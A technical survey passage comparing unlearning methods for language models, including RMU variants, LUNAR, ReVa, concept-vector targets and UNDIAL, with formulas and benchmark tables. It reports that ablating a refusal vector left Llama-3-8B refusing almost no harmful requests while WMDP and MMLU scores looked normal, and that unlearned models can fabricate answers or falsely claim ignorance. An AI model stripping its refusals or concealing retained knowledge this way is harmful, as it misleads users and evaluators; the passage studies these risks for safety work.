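where x is a forget-set text and β is a setting. They tried β at 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. The frozen copy can supply the lengths in its first pass over the data, so training takes no longer.

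In the calculation above, an activation perpendicular to u now has a squared distance from the target of (1 + β²) times its own squared length. A shift along u removes β²/(1 + β²) of this squared distance, which is 96% at any layer when β is 5. This is why the method can lower the forget loss in layers where RMU with a short target cannot. As with RMU, though, a lower forget loss is weak evidence that the model has lost information.

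Across layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU's scores averaged 13.1 points lower than RMU's on WMDP biology and 3.6 points lower on cybersecurity. Across layers 11 to 31, the gaps were 15.6 and 9.6 points. The comparison favours Adaptive RMU because RMU kept the coefficient c at 6.5 for every layer, although Li and colleagues had tuned that value for layer 7. The results show that one fixed coefficient does not suit every layer, but a separate search for c at each layer, which Adaptive RMU mostly avoids, might have closed much of the gap.

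Adaptive RMU has a smaller advantage at layer 7, where RMU does have a suitable coefficient. Adaptive RMU scored 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, against 28.8% on both for RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0% against 56.8%.

On other models, the results of Dang and colleagues vary a great deal from layer to layer. These are Adaptive RMU's scores, in per cent, at a selection of layers:

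| Layer | Yi-6B biology | Yi-6B MMLU | Llama-3-8B biology | Llama-3-8B MMLU | Mistral-7B biology | Mistral-7B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 28.0 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 59.4 | 28.2 | 59.7 | 27.6 | 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 56.5 | 29.3 | 60.0 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 33.7 | 60.1 | 24.5 | 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 | 48.1 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 27.6 | 35.1 |
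| 15 | 27.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 60.9 | 25.4 | 44.9 |
| 19 | 27.1 | 56.7 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 38.4 | 56.2 |
| 24 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| 31 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 58.2 |

RMU works at layer 7 on all three models, with a loss of two to four points on MMLU. But on Yi-6B it fails completely at layer 8 and works again at layer 9, where the biology score falls to 26.2%. On Mistral-7B, applying RMU at layer 11 removes the biology knowledge but also ruins the model. From layer 25 upwards, RMU lowers the biology score by less than ten points on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Yi-6B, the score still falls to between 39% and 46% at layers 25 to 30. Activation length cannot explain why RMU fails at layer 8 of Yi-6B but works at layers 7 and 9, so the layer still has to be found by search.

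A β that suits one forget set may also be too strong for another. When Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU at layer 7 to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on the other MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. In a similar earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by only about four points.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, had less success with both RMU and Adaptive RMU. They used a combined score that rises as WMDP accuracy falls and drops to zero when MMLU accuracy falls to chance. A model with 60% on MMLU can score at most 0.47. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B by 0.01 or less. Adaptive RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.29 to 0.32 but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero,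 although Dang and colleagues had used it on Mistral-7B without trouble. The settings probably account for the difference.

Atil and colleagues propose a loss that does not depend on the length, replacing the squared distance with one minus the cosine of the angle between the activation and c·u. Their formula still contains c, but c cancels out because a vector's length does not affect its angle. Their version also adjusts the retain weight during training. It scored best on three of the four models, with 0.43 on Mistral-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to zero, so the method still needs checking even with one fewer setting to choose.

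### Disturbing some features more than others

RMU's target ignores what the text is about. Chen and colleagues try to make the disturbance depend on the forget set, in a method they call Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU). They average the activations over forget-set text to get $v_f$ and over retain-set text to get $v_r$, and compare the two entry by entry:

$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

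where ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The formula presumably uses the size of each entry, since activations can be negative and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.) Dividing I by its largest entry gives an importance between 0 and 1 for every feature, meaning every entry of the activation. The target is

$$c\,V \odot I$$

where each entry of V is +1 or −1 at random and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Features that are more active on forget-set text therefore receive larger targets.

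The selectivity is only partial because the loss still measures the distance to the target in every feature. When a feature's importance is near zero, training pushes the feature towards zero instead of leaving it unchanged.

With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU lowered Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score to 27.2% and kept MMLU at 57.1%, compared with 28.4% and 56.9% for RMU. The 1.2-point gap on WMDP, measured on about 3,300 questions, is small enough to be due to chance.

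SRMU looks more useful when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set, the case in which Li and colleagues had found RMU unsatisfactory. Dang and colleagues found that 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of word pairs in the biology retain set also occurred in the forget set. For cybersecurity, the figures were 27.5% and 12.3%. Adaptive RMU failed at almost every layer with these retain sets. At layers 6 and 10 it lowered the biology score to below 30%, but MMLU also fell to about 30%.

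With the same overlapping sets, Chen and colleagues compared the methods at similar levels of general ability:

| Zephyr-7B, retain set from the same field | Average WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 37.7 | 52.5 |

SRMU removed 57% of the margin above chance, compared with 33% for RMU, but the model still kept much of the hazardous knowledge and lost six points on MMLU. Anyone who can use Wikitext would do better with plain RMU.

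It is also unclear which part of SRMU helps. Removing the importance weights lowered MMLU to 51.7%, but it also made the target longer, since the weights shrink most of its entries. Replacing the +1 and −1 entries with RMU's random numbers between 0 and 1 changed the results little, with WMDP averaging 27.6% and MMLU 56.7%. Yet setting every entry of V to +1 lowered MMLU to 28.8%, close to chance. RMU's random vectors lie only about 30 degrees from the all-ones vector, so it is hard to see why the all-ones target lowers MMLU so much more. Its length may be part of the reason, since it is about 1.7 times as long.

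### Moving activations to where the model refuses

A model whose activations have been redirected toward a random vector often answers with gibberish or fabrications. *Unlearners Can Lie* gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After RMU, a model asked about the drug fabricated a description of it. A user who trusts such an answer could be worse off than one who gets no answer.

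Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, make the model say that it cannot answer. They collect reference prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or 200 questions about fictitious countries, creatures and laws. The difference between the average activation on those prompts and the average on the forget set is

$$r = \bar h_{\text{reference}} - \bar h_{\text{forget}}$$

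and the target for each forget-set activation is

$$h_{\text{frozen}} + r$$

*TULIP* (2026) introduces a method that chooses the layer separately for each input. The paper writes the LUNAR target with a coefficient in front of r, so that a user can vary the strength.

LUNAR changes only the last weight matrix in the feed-forward part of each chosen layer, and usually only one layer is chosen. Because that matrix acts linearly, Shen and colleagues can find the best weights by solving a least-squares problem. Solving it directly takes a lot of computation when the matrix is large, so they train in the usual way instead, but the solution shows that there is an optimum for training to approach.

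To pick the layer, they generate answers and convert them into vectors that represent their meaning. They prefer the layer whose answers are closest to a reply such as "I apologize that I don't have access to this information" and far from refusals that cite unrelated reasons, such as danger or ethics. The second condition matters when the reference prompts are harmful, since the model would otherwise refuse to discuss a contract by claiming that contracts are unethical.

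The main test of LUNAR uses PISTOL, a dataset about fictitious entities. When asked when a contract between two invented companies took effect, models trained with most of the older methods gave a made-up date. LUNAR's model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. LUNAR scored 2.9 to 11.7 times better than the methods it was compared with, on a measure that combines overlap with the forgotten answers and loss of the retained ones.

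That score is best when the model's output has no overlap with the forgotten answers, which a model retrained without the contracts would not achieve. The retrained model in Shen and colleagues' example also invented a date. LUNAR's target behaviour is therefore better for users than the retrained model's, although this makes it a worse match for that model.

The form of the target affects what survives inside the model. RMU sends every forget-set activation to the same point, so a perfect run erases the differences between them. LUNAR adds the same vector r to each activation, so its loss can reach zero with every difference intact. A LUNAR model learns to redirect the question, but the loss does not require it to lose the answer.

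*Unlearners Can Lie* proposes ReVa, a method intended to achieve both effects. ReVa fine-tunes a model that has already gone through RMU so that its activations on forgotten material align with a refusal vector, a direction that represents declining to answer.

The main measure is how often the model refuses a question about forgotten material and refuses again when asked a second time. A model that refuses 60% of questions at first, and repeats half of those refusals, scores 30%. ReVa scored highest, at nearly double the next best method, and also improved the model's honesty on retained material. Training a model directly on "I don't know" answers was less reliable. Such a model could refuse often while still picking the right options on WMDP.

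ReVa's refusals are more helpful than fabrications, but they are not honest if the earlier RMU step left the knowledge in the weights, because the model's "I don't know" is then false.

### Targets that stand for a concept

Many behaviours, including refusal, seem to correspond to directions in a model's activations. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues test such a direction as the target. To find one, they take two sets of prompts that differ in some concept, such as true and false answers, and train a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector λ.

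They use it in two ways. Representational Addition (RAd) has the target

$$h_{\text{frozen}} + c\,\lambda$$

and Representational Ablation (RAb) has the target

$$h_{\text{frozen}} - c\,\langle h_{\text{frozen}}, \lambda\rangle\,\lambda$$

The product ⟨h, λ⟩ measures how far the activation extends along λ. Both methods use RMU's retain loss, with Wikitext as the retain set.

They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In the part called MC1, the model has to pick the one correct option. The results on Zephyr-7B were as follows:

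| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| RAd, random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| RAd, truthfulness vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| RAb, random vector | 50.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 |
| RAb, truthfulness vector | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 |

Adding the truthfulness vector unlearned almost as well as adding a random one and raised MC1 by 5.9 points. Ablating the truthfulness vector lowered MC1 by 12.9 points. Ablating a random vector produced hardly any unlearning. On Mistral-7B, adding the truthfulness vector also raised MC1 by 5.9 points, and WMDP accuracy was 25.0%.

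The TruthfulQA questions have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, so RAd must have changed activations well outside the forget set. This can happen because the retain loss holds activations in place only on text like Wikipedia's, which looks quite different from a short question or a chat instruction. Part of the shift that training produces on hazardous text can therefore also occur on these prompts. The effect is mostly noise when the shift points in a random direction, but a shift towards a concept changes the model's behaviour.

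Dang and colleagues found that adding the vectors while the model runs, with no training, changed the TruthfulQA scores but either left WMDP and MMLU unchanged or lowered both. RMU's forgetting is selective because its training includes a retain loss.

A developer could make use of the side effect. With a vector for the instruction "name the capital", Zephyr-7B gave the right capital for 69.0% of countries without being told the task, up from 24.6%. A vector for French raised the share of its answers containing French from 22% to 51%. Another language model judged answers to WMDP questions more grammatical with concept vectors than with random vectors, though answers to MMLU questions got worse.

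Stronger effects can come with a larger loss of general knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector that imitates the effect of five worked examples raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 10.1% to 47.2%. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.8% to 58.7%, and on WMDP it fell only to 41.6%, from 64.4%.

The refusal experiments show the risk most clearly. When Dang and colleagues added a refusal vector to Llama-3-8B, the model refused every harmless instruction in their test, compared with 3.8% before. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, while its WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, so those two benchmarks alone would suggest that the method had worked very well.

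By contrast, ablating the refusal vector cut the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 98.1% to 1.9%, while accuracy on WMDP fell to 38.4%. A developer could publish such a model as one with its hazardous knowledge removed, even though it also refused almost no harmful instructions. This could happen by accident if a target direction chosen for another purpose overlapped with the refusal direction.

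RMU seems harder to control in this way. When Dang and colleagues used the truthfulness vector as RMU's target, MC1 rose by only 0.5 points on Zephyr-7B and 3.0 on Mistral-7B. RMU replaces the activation with the target, whereas RAd adds to the original activation. Keeping the original activation may help later layers combine the concept with the question, though the experiment does not test this.

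"Ablation" is a slightly misleading name for what RAb does here. Setting c to 1 would remove the part of the activation that lies along λ, but the truthfulness run on Zephyr-7B used a c of 50, which turns a component of 1 into −49. Such a large push in the opposite direction complicates the claim that ablating a random vector does not unlearn. Dang and colleagues report random-vector runs of RAb beside runs for several concepts, each with its own c. If the random runs used the same c as the concept runs beside them, the WMDP score of Zephyr-7B was 52.1% at a c of 40, 50.2% at 50, 47.9% at 68 and 37.7% at 120. The failure to unlearn would then depend a good deal on c. Only a small part of the activation lies along a random vector, so RAb needs a larger c before the push becomes disruptive.

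### Whether a random vector avoids every concept

If a concept vector can have such effects, a random vector might cause them by chance. Dang and colleagues offer a proof that this is unlikely. For a unit vector u drawn uniformly from all directions in d dimensions, and any fixed concept vector λ, they show that

$$P\left(|\langle u, \lambda\rangle| \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - 2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

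When d is 4,096, the cosine between u and λ has at most a 1.2% chance of exceeding 0.05 in absolute value. Measured cosines between random vectors and the truthfulness, sentiment and refusal vectors also clustered around zero.

RMU's u does not satisfy the proof's assumption, because every draw lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are equal. Whether it avoids a concept depends on where the concept lies relative to that vector. Splitting u into its part along the equal-entries vector and a random remainder gives

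$$\cos(u, \lambda) \approx 0.87 \times \frac{\text{mean of the entries of } \lambda}{\text{root mean square of the entries of } \lambda}$$

plus or minus about 0.016 when d is 4,096. If the concept's positive and negative entries balance, the first term vanishes and u is almost perpendicular to the concept. In that case RMU's u does even better than the proof requires, because its random remainder has only half the length of a full random vector. But if the mean is half the typical size of an entry, the cosine is about 0.43. Drawing u again would not help, since every draw shares the same lean.

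The little direct evidence available is reassuring. Atil and colleagues trained a classifier for toxic language on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. Its weights ranged from about −0.45 to 0.45, roughly symmetrically around zero, so RMU's u would be close to perpendicular to that concept's direction. This result covers one concept in one model and may not hold for others, such as refusal. A user can check any particular run by calculating the cosine between u and the concept's direction before training, or avoid the problem by drawing u's entries from a distribution centred on zero.

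A small cosine does not guarantee harmless results. A random target direction does not favour any particular behaviour, but a strong enough push towards it can still disrupt one the model already has. In one of Dang and colleagues' sentiment experiments, the original Mistral-7B labelled 89.8% of positive film reviews correctly. After RAd with a random vector, it labelled 6.1% correctly and answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2%, although its MMLU score was still 51.3%.

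### What speaks for each choice

For a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, layer 7 is the sensible starting point because it has worked on more models than any other. If it fails, the neighbouring layers are worth trying. Deep layers are poor choices because they need very long targets and have few layers above them to disrupt. A coefficient c somewhat larger than the measured activation length gives RMU a target it can reach. Adaptive RMU is worth using when the search covers many layers or when activation lengths vary a lot between models. Its β needs the same caution as c, with MMLU and related harmless subjects checked at each value.

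A random target is most justified when safety matters more than answer quality. It is the simplest target to set up, it has no intended side effect, and RMU's version is at least meant to erase the differences between forget-set activations. SRMU's extra setting is justified only when the forget and retain sets have to come from the same field and partial forgetting is acceptable.

LUNAR and ReVa suit products whose users will ask about the forgotten material and should get a clear reply. LUNAR fits requests to stop discussing particular people or contracts when the developer controls access to the weights. ReVa is the better candidate for hazardous knowledge because it starts with RMU's disruption. There is little evidence for either method outside its own paper.

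Concept vectors are harder to recommend. Dang and colleagues built RAd and RAb to test a hypothesis and do not present them as better ways to unlearn. A developer who wants a more truthful model can train for that separately and measure the result. The experiments matter more to people who receive an unlearned model from someone else. They should ask which target the developer used, and should test how the model responds to both harmful and harmless requests, because WMDP and MMLU scores can look normal even when refusal of either kind of request has changed completely.

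## Running UNDIAL: lowering a token's logit and training on the result

RMU trains a model towards a fixed vector, whereas UNDIAL trains it towards a fixed probability distribution at each position in the forget set. Dong and colleagues compute these distributions from the original model's logits.

### The procedure

Like RMU, UNDIAL uses a frozen copy of the model and a copy that training updates. The frozen copy reads a forget-set text and produces a full set of logits at each position. At position t, the program subtracts γ, the unlearning strength, from the logit of the token $x_t$ that comes next, and leaves the other logits alone:

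$$z_i^{\text{adjusted}} = \begin{cases} z_i - \gamma & \text{if } i = x_t \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Softmax turns the adjusted logits into a target distribution q. The updated copy then reads the same text and makes its own prediction p at each position. The loss adds up the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(q_t, p_t)\right], \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

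If q put all its probability on the true next token, the cross-entropy H would reduce to the ordinary prediction loss, −log p for that token, and the model would learn the text instead of forgetting it.

The targets never change, so a program could compute them once and store them. But the first dataset that Dong and colleagues used has 3 million tokens, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000, that would mean storing 150 billion numbers. Running the frozen copy again at every step, as their code does, is easier. With a large model, the second copy can also take up too much memory. LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Switching those matrices off gives back the frozen model, so one copy is enough.

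The code printed in the paper sets γ to 10. It returns a separate loss for every token, including padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to the same length. Anyone adapting it has to average the losses and leave out any padding.

### What the subtraction does to a probability

Let p be the probability that the frozen model gives to the true next token k. After the subtraction, softmax gives it

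$$p' = \frac{e^{z_k - \gamma}}{e^{z_k - \gamma} + \sum_{i \neq k} e^{z_i}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the original softmax denominator turns $e^{z_k}$ into p and the sum over the other tokens into 1 − p:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\gamma}}$$

The probability of every other token is divided by this same denominator, so the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. Subtracting γ from a token's logit divides that token's odds, p/(1 − p), by $e^{\gamma}$, which is about 20 when γ is 3 and about 22,000 when γ is 10.

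Suppose the frozen model gives the true next token a probability of 0.90 and two alternatives 0.06 and 0.04. With γ at 3, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.050 = 0.045 and the denominator is 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.145. The three probabilities become about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. With γ at 10, they become about 0.0004, 0.60 and 0.40.

The true token is no longer the most likely once γ exceeds the gap between its logit and the runner-up's. Here the gap is log(0.90/0.06), or 2.71. If the model always outputs its most likely token, a γ of 2.5 would leave its answer unchanged, but a γ of 3 would change it to the runner-up.

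The same γ has very different effects on tokens of different certainty:

| Original probability | Target with γ = 3 | Target with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.00005 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9998 | 0.82 |

A fixed γ has the least effect on the tokens the model has memorised best, which are often the ones a deletion request is about. If the original model gives each token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.999, it reproduces the passage 95% of the time when sampling at random. A model that matched the target for γ = 3 would still reproduce it 37% of the time, and every time if it always picked the likeliest token. Measuring the logit gaps on the forget set before choosing γ is therefore worthwhile, and takes one pass through the frozen model.

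As γ grows, the target approaches the original distribution with the true token's probability set to 0 and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. In the example, this limit is 0, 0.60 and 0.40, and the target at γ = 10 is almost there. Raising γ further matters only for tokens with extreme probabilities.

Removing a token from the distribution causes a problem when the model was nearly certain of it. If the true token had a probability of 0.999, an alternative with a probability of 0.0004 rises to 0.40. The original training did little to make the ranking of such unlikely alternatives accurate, but UNDIAL makes them the model's top predictions.

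### Why training settles

Writing the cross-entropy in terms of the updated model's logits shows where training stops:

$$H(q,p) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i} - \sum_i q_i z_i, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

The gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. In the example with γ = 3, it starts at 0.59 for the true token and at −0.35 and −0.24 for the alternatives, so a training step lowers the true token's logit and raises the other two. The gradient shrinks as the model's distribution approaches the target and is zero when they match.

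The loss does not fall to zero, though. In the example, it starts at 2.09 and cannot go below 1.08, the entropy of the target distribution. Subtracting this entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence is the better number to watch during training because it reaches zero when the two distributions match.

Gradient ascent instead lowers log p for the true token. The gradient of log p is 1 − p on that token's logit and $-p_i$ on each of the others. In the example, the gradient on the true token's logit starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.9996 by the time the token's probability has fallen to 0.0004. Ascent therefore pushes harder as the model forgets the token, and it never stops pushing because its loss has no bound.

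Dong and colleagues describe NPO as maximising a loss in the same way, but this is not quite accurate. For an answer whose probability has fallen to a fraction r of its original value, the NPO loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the answer's probability does, which no finite logits can achieve. NPO training therefore slows down but has no stopping point.

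Georgiev, Park and colleagues use the term "missing targets problem" for a group of failures in methods that combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. One is that these methods assume a properly unlearned model would always predict the forget set worse than the original model does. This is often false, because a model can predict text it wasn't trained on if it was trained on similar text. UNDIAL supplies a target but makes much the same assumption, since it lowers every true token's logit by γ whether or not a model retrained without the forget set would still have predicted that token.

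The argument about gradients treats the logits at each position as if training could adjust them separately, but all positions share the same weights, so the model may settle at a compromise that misses many of its targets. The loss also covers only the forget set. Reaching a stopping point limits the damage to other abilities, but nothing in the loss protects them directly.

### Training only on nouns and names

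UNDIAL lowers the logits for names and dates, but also for commas and words like "of" and "the". A model can forget a news article and still predict "of" after "Secretary", and training it not to predict "of" there can make its output less grammatical.

Focused UNDIAL (FUNDIAL) leaves such words out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focused}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}_e(x_t)\, H(q_t, p_t)\right]$$

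The indicator $\mathbb{1}_e$ is 1 if the token belongs to a chosen class and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues marked the tokens with spaCy, a program that labels parts of speech and names. They tried one version for nouns and one for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. On memorised text, both versions balanced forgetting and fluency better than plain UNDIAL. Training also stayed stable for up to 100 passes through the forget set with γ at 30.

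The gain makes sense because FUNDIAL no longer trains the model to avoid ordinary grammar. But Dong and colleagues concede that nouns and names only roughly match sensitive information. The secret in a medical record might be a verb or an adjective. A parser built for ordinary prose may also miss computer code or passwords in the forget set. When a request concerns known strings, such as an email address, marking those strings directly would be more precise.

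A tokeniser often splits a name into several pieces. Once the first piece is in the context, the model may give each remaining piece a probability near 1, and subtracting a fixed γ from its logit then barely lowers that probability. Lowering the first piece's logit matters most, because the model is unlikely to produce the rest of the name without it.

### Memorised text in GPT-Neo

Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on 15,000 sequences of 200 tokens from a public challenge on extracting training data. Earlier work had shown that GPT-Neo models had memorised these sequences. They include the headers of software translation files, which contain names and email addresses.

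They measured forgetting by extraction likelihood. The model is given the start of a memorised sequence and continues it, and the score is the share of three-token strings in its continuation that also occur in the real one. To save time, they used only every fortieth token as a starting point.

To check for damage, they had the models continue passages from Wikipedia. MAUVE scores how closely such generated text resembles human writing, with higher scores being better. Perplexity measures how hard the text is to predict, and repetition is the share of repeated three-token strings. They also averaged accuracy on six question-answering tests. For gradient ascent and NPO, they varied the number of passes through the forget set (epochs), and for UNDIAL they varied γ. These are the results for the smallest model, which has 125 million weights:

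| GPT-Neo 125M | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 epoch | 0.174 | 0.573 | 15.1 | 0.053 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 | 0.404 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
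| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 | 0.499 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 64.6 | 0.005 | 0.498 |

For moderate forgetting, UNDIAL had no clear advantage over NPO. Both cut extraction likelihood by a little under half, and NPO did so with slightly better MAUVE and perplexity. UNDIAL did better when forgetting went further. After a second epoch, NPO's MAUVE score had fallen to 0.026, while UNDIAL with γ at 10 forgot more and still scored 0.450.

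Perplexity is misleading for gradient ascent. It improves from 17.2 to 3.4 because after five epochs the model repeats "the" endlessly, which is easy to predict. UNDIAL produces little repetition, but its text becomes increasingly odd. Dong and colleagues describe its output at low extraction likelihood as high-quality, which seems generous when perplexity has almost quadrupled and MAUVE has fallen by 37%.

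Setting γ to 10 or 30 gives almost the same results, as the formula predicts, because at both values the target for most tokens is already close to the original distribution with the true token removed.

The question-answering scores are weaker evidence that UNDIAL preserved the model's abilities. The original model scored 28% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and 52% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Scores this close to guessing would barely fall even if unlearning had damaged the model.

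Larger models came out of the procedure with much better text. Dong and colleagues ran UNDIAL on GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, using LoRA for the larger one:

| Model | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity | Memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, original | 0.344 | 0.781 | 10.5 | 0.953 |
| 1.3B, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.772 | 12.7 | 0.795 |
| 1.3B, γ = 10 | 0.070 | 0.736 | 15.3 | 0.777 |
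| 2.7B, original | 0.389 | 0.800 | 9.4 | 0.966 |
| 2.7B, γ = 3 | 0.151 | 0.795 | 10.0 | 0.803 |
| 2.7B, γ = 10 | 0.089 | 0.774 | 10.8 | 0.768 |

Memorisation accuracy, the share of positions at which the model ranks the true next token first given the real preceding text, stayed surprisingly high. With γ at 10, the true token stays first in the target only if the original model gave it over 22,000 times the probability of any other token. A model that matched its targets would therefore rank the true token first far less often than the observed 77% of the time, unless most of the text consisted of such tokens. Even then, raising γ from 3 to 10 should have lowered the accuracy by more than the observed two to four points.

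More likely, training stopped well short of the target. That would also explain part of the improvement in fluency, since smaller changes to the model do less damage. So smooth training does not guarantee that the model ends up near its target distribution.

Extraction likelihood fell much further than memorisation accuracy because it tests whole continuations. One wrong token early on can lead the model away from the memorised text, since each new token depends on the ones it has already generated. If a model predicts the true token 78% of the time at each step, independently, it gets ten in a row right only 8% of the time. Someone who has most of a document could still get the model to fill in many of the gaps by supplying the correct text at each step.

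### News articles and repeated requests

In a second test, Dong and colleagues used LoRA on one graphics processor to train LLaMA-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on the BBC articles from MUSE. As γ varied, UNDIAL gave a better trade-off between forgetting some articles and remembering others than gradient ascent or NPO did, with or without a retain loss. UNDIAL used no retain set.

They also tracked the KL divergence from the MUSE reference models during training. Unlike with gradient ascent and NPO, the divergence levelled off with UNDIAL, for learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ and for γ values of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Increasing the subtraction from γ = 2 to 4 or 8 left the model at a similar distance from the retrained model on the forget set, but larger values of γ moved it further from its reference on the articles it should remember.

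Dong and colleagues then enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens. UNDIAL kept its score on the retained articles reasonably well, while the scores of gradient ascent and NPO dropped sharply. In a separate experiment with four successive unlearning requests, UNDIAL still scored above 0.4 at the end, while the other methods fell close to zero, even with retain losses.

This is good evidence that training is stable, although the figures for the other methods come from the MUSE paper and not from new runs. Both experiments measure only what the model kept, so a method that did nothing would score perfectly. They therefore can't show whether UNDIAL still forgets well when the forget set is large, or whether text from the first request stays forgotten after the fourth.

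When unlearning requests arrive one after another, the natural choice is to compute the targets for each request with the model that resulted from the previous one. Targets from the original model could reintroduce names that an earlier request had removed.

Dong and colleagues did not test resistance to recovery, for example by training an unlearned model further to see whether the memorised text returned.

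### What happened when others ran it

Later implementations often add a retain loss. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, present a shared code library for unlearning whose version of UNDIAL minimises

$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where the retain term is the ordinary prediction loss on retain-set text. They write β for the amount subtracted from the logit and use γ for the weight of the forget loss, so a value of γ copied from the original paper into this library would set the wrong thing.

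Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, also added a retain loss, in their case the KL divergence from the original model on retain-set text. They ran UNDIAL on the same MUSE articles and the same 7-billion-weight model for ten epochs, with these scores for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones:

| LLaMA-2 7B | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Verbatim completion of forgotten articles |
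|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Retrained | 33.9 | 52.3 | 20.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵, γ = 2 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.4 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵, γ = 4 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵, γ = 8 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 40.8 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴, γ = 2 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 22.6 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴, γ = 4 | 18.7 | 26.5 | 21.2 |

No run collapsed, which agrees with Dong and colleagues, but none came close to the retrained model. At the lower learning rate, the model still answered most questions about the articles it was meant to forget. At the higher one, it forgot more than the retrained model would have and lost about half its score on the retained articles. The learning rate mattered far more than γ, so the claim that UNDIAL is insensitive to its settings holds only for training stability.

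Vasilev and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their results call for some caution. A learning rate between the two might have given a better compromise. But their own method, which trained with the same kind of retain loss, also scored above 52 on the forgotten articles in every run.

Their analysis of the targets raises a more basic doubt. On 100 samples from the forget set, they found that UNDIAL's target distributions were further from the retrained model's predictions than the original model's unaltered predictions were. The targets came closer only as γ shrank towards zero. This would make sense if much of the text consists of tokens that any competent model can predict, because UNDIAL suppresses those tokens too, while the retrained model still predicts them correctly. The result is harder to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' finding that UNDIAL brought the model closer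 to the reference on the forget set.

UNDIAL also did little to hide that the model had trained on the articles. On MUSE's scale for this, 0 matches the retrained model. The original model scored −99.8, and the scores after UNDIAL in these runs were between −99.8 and −96.9.

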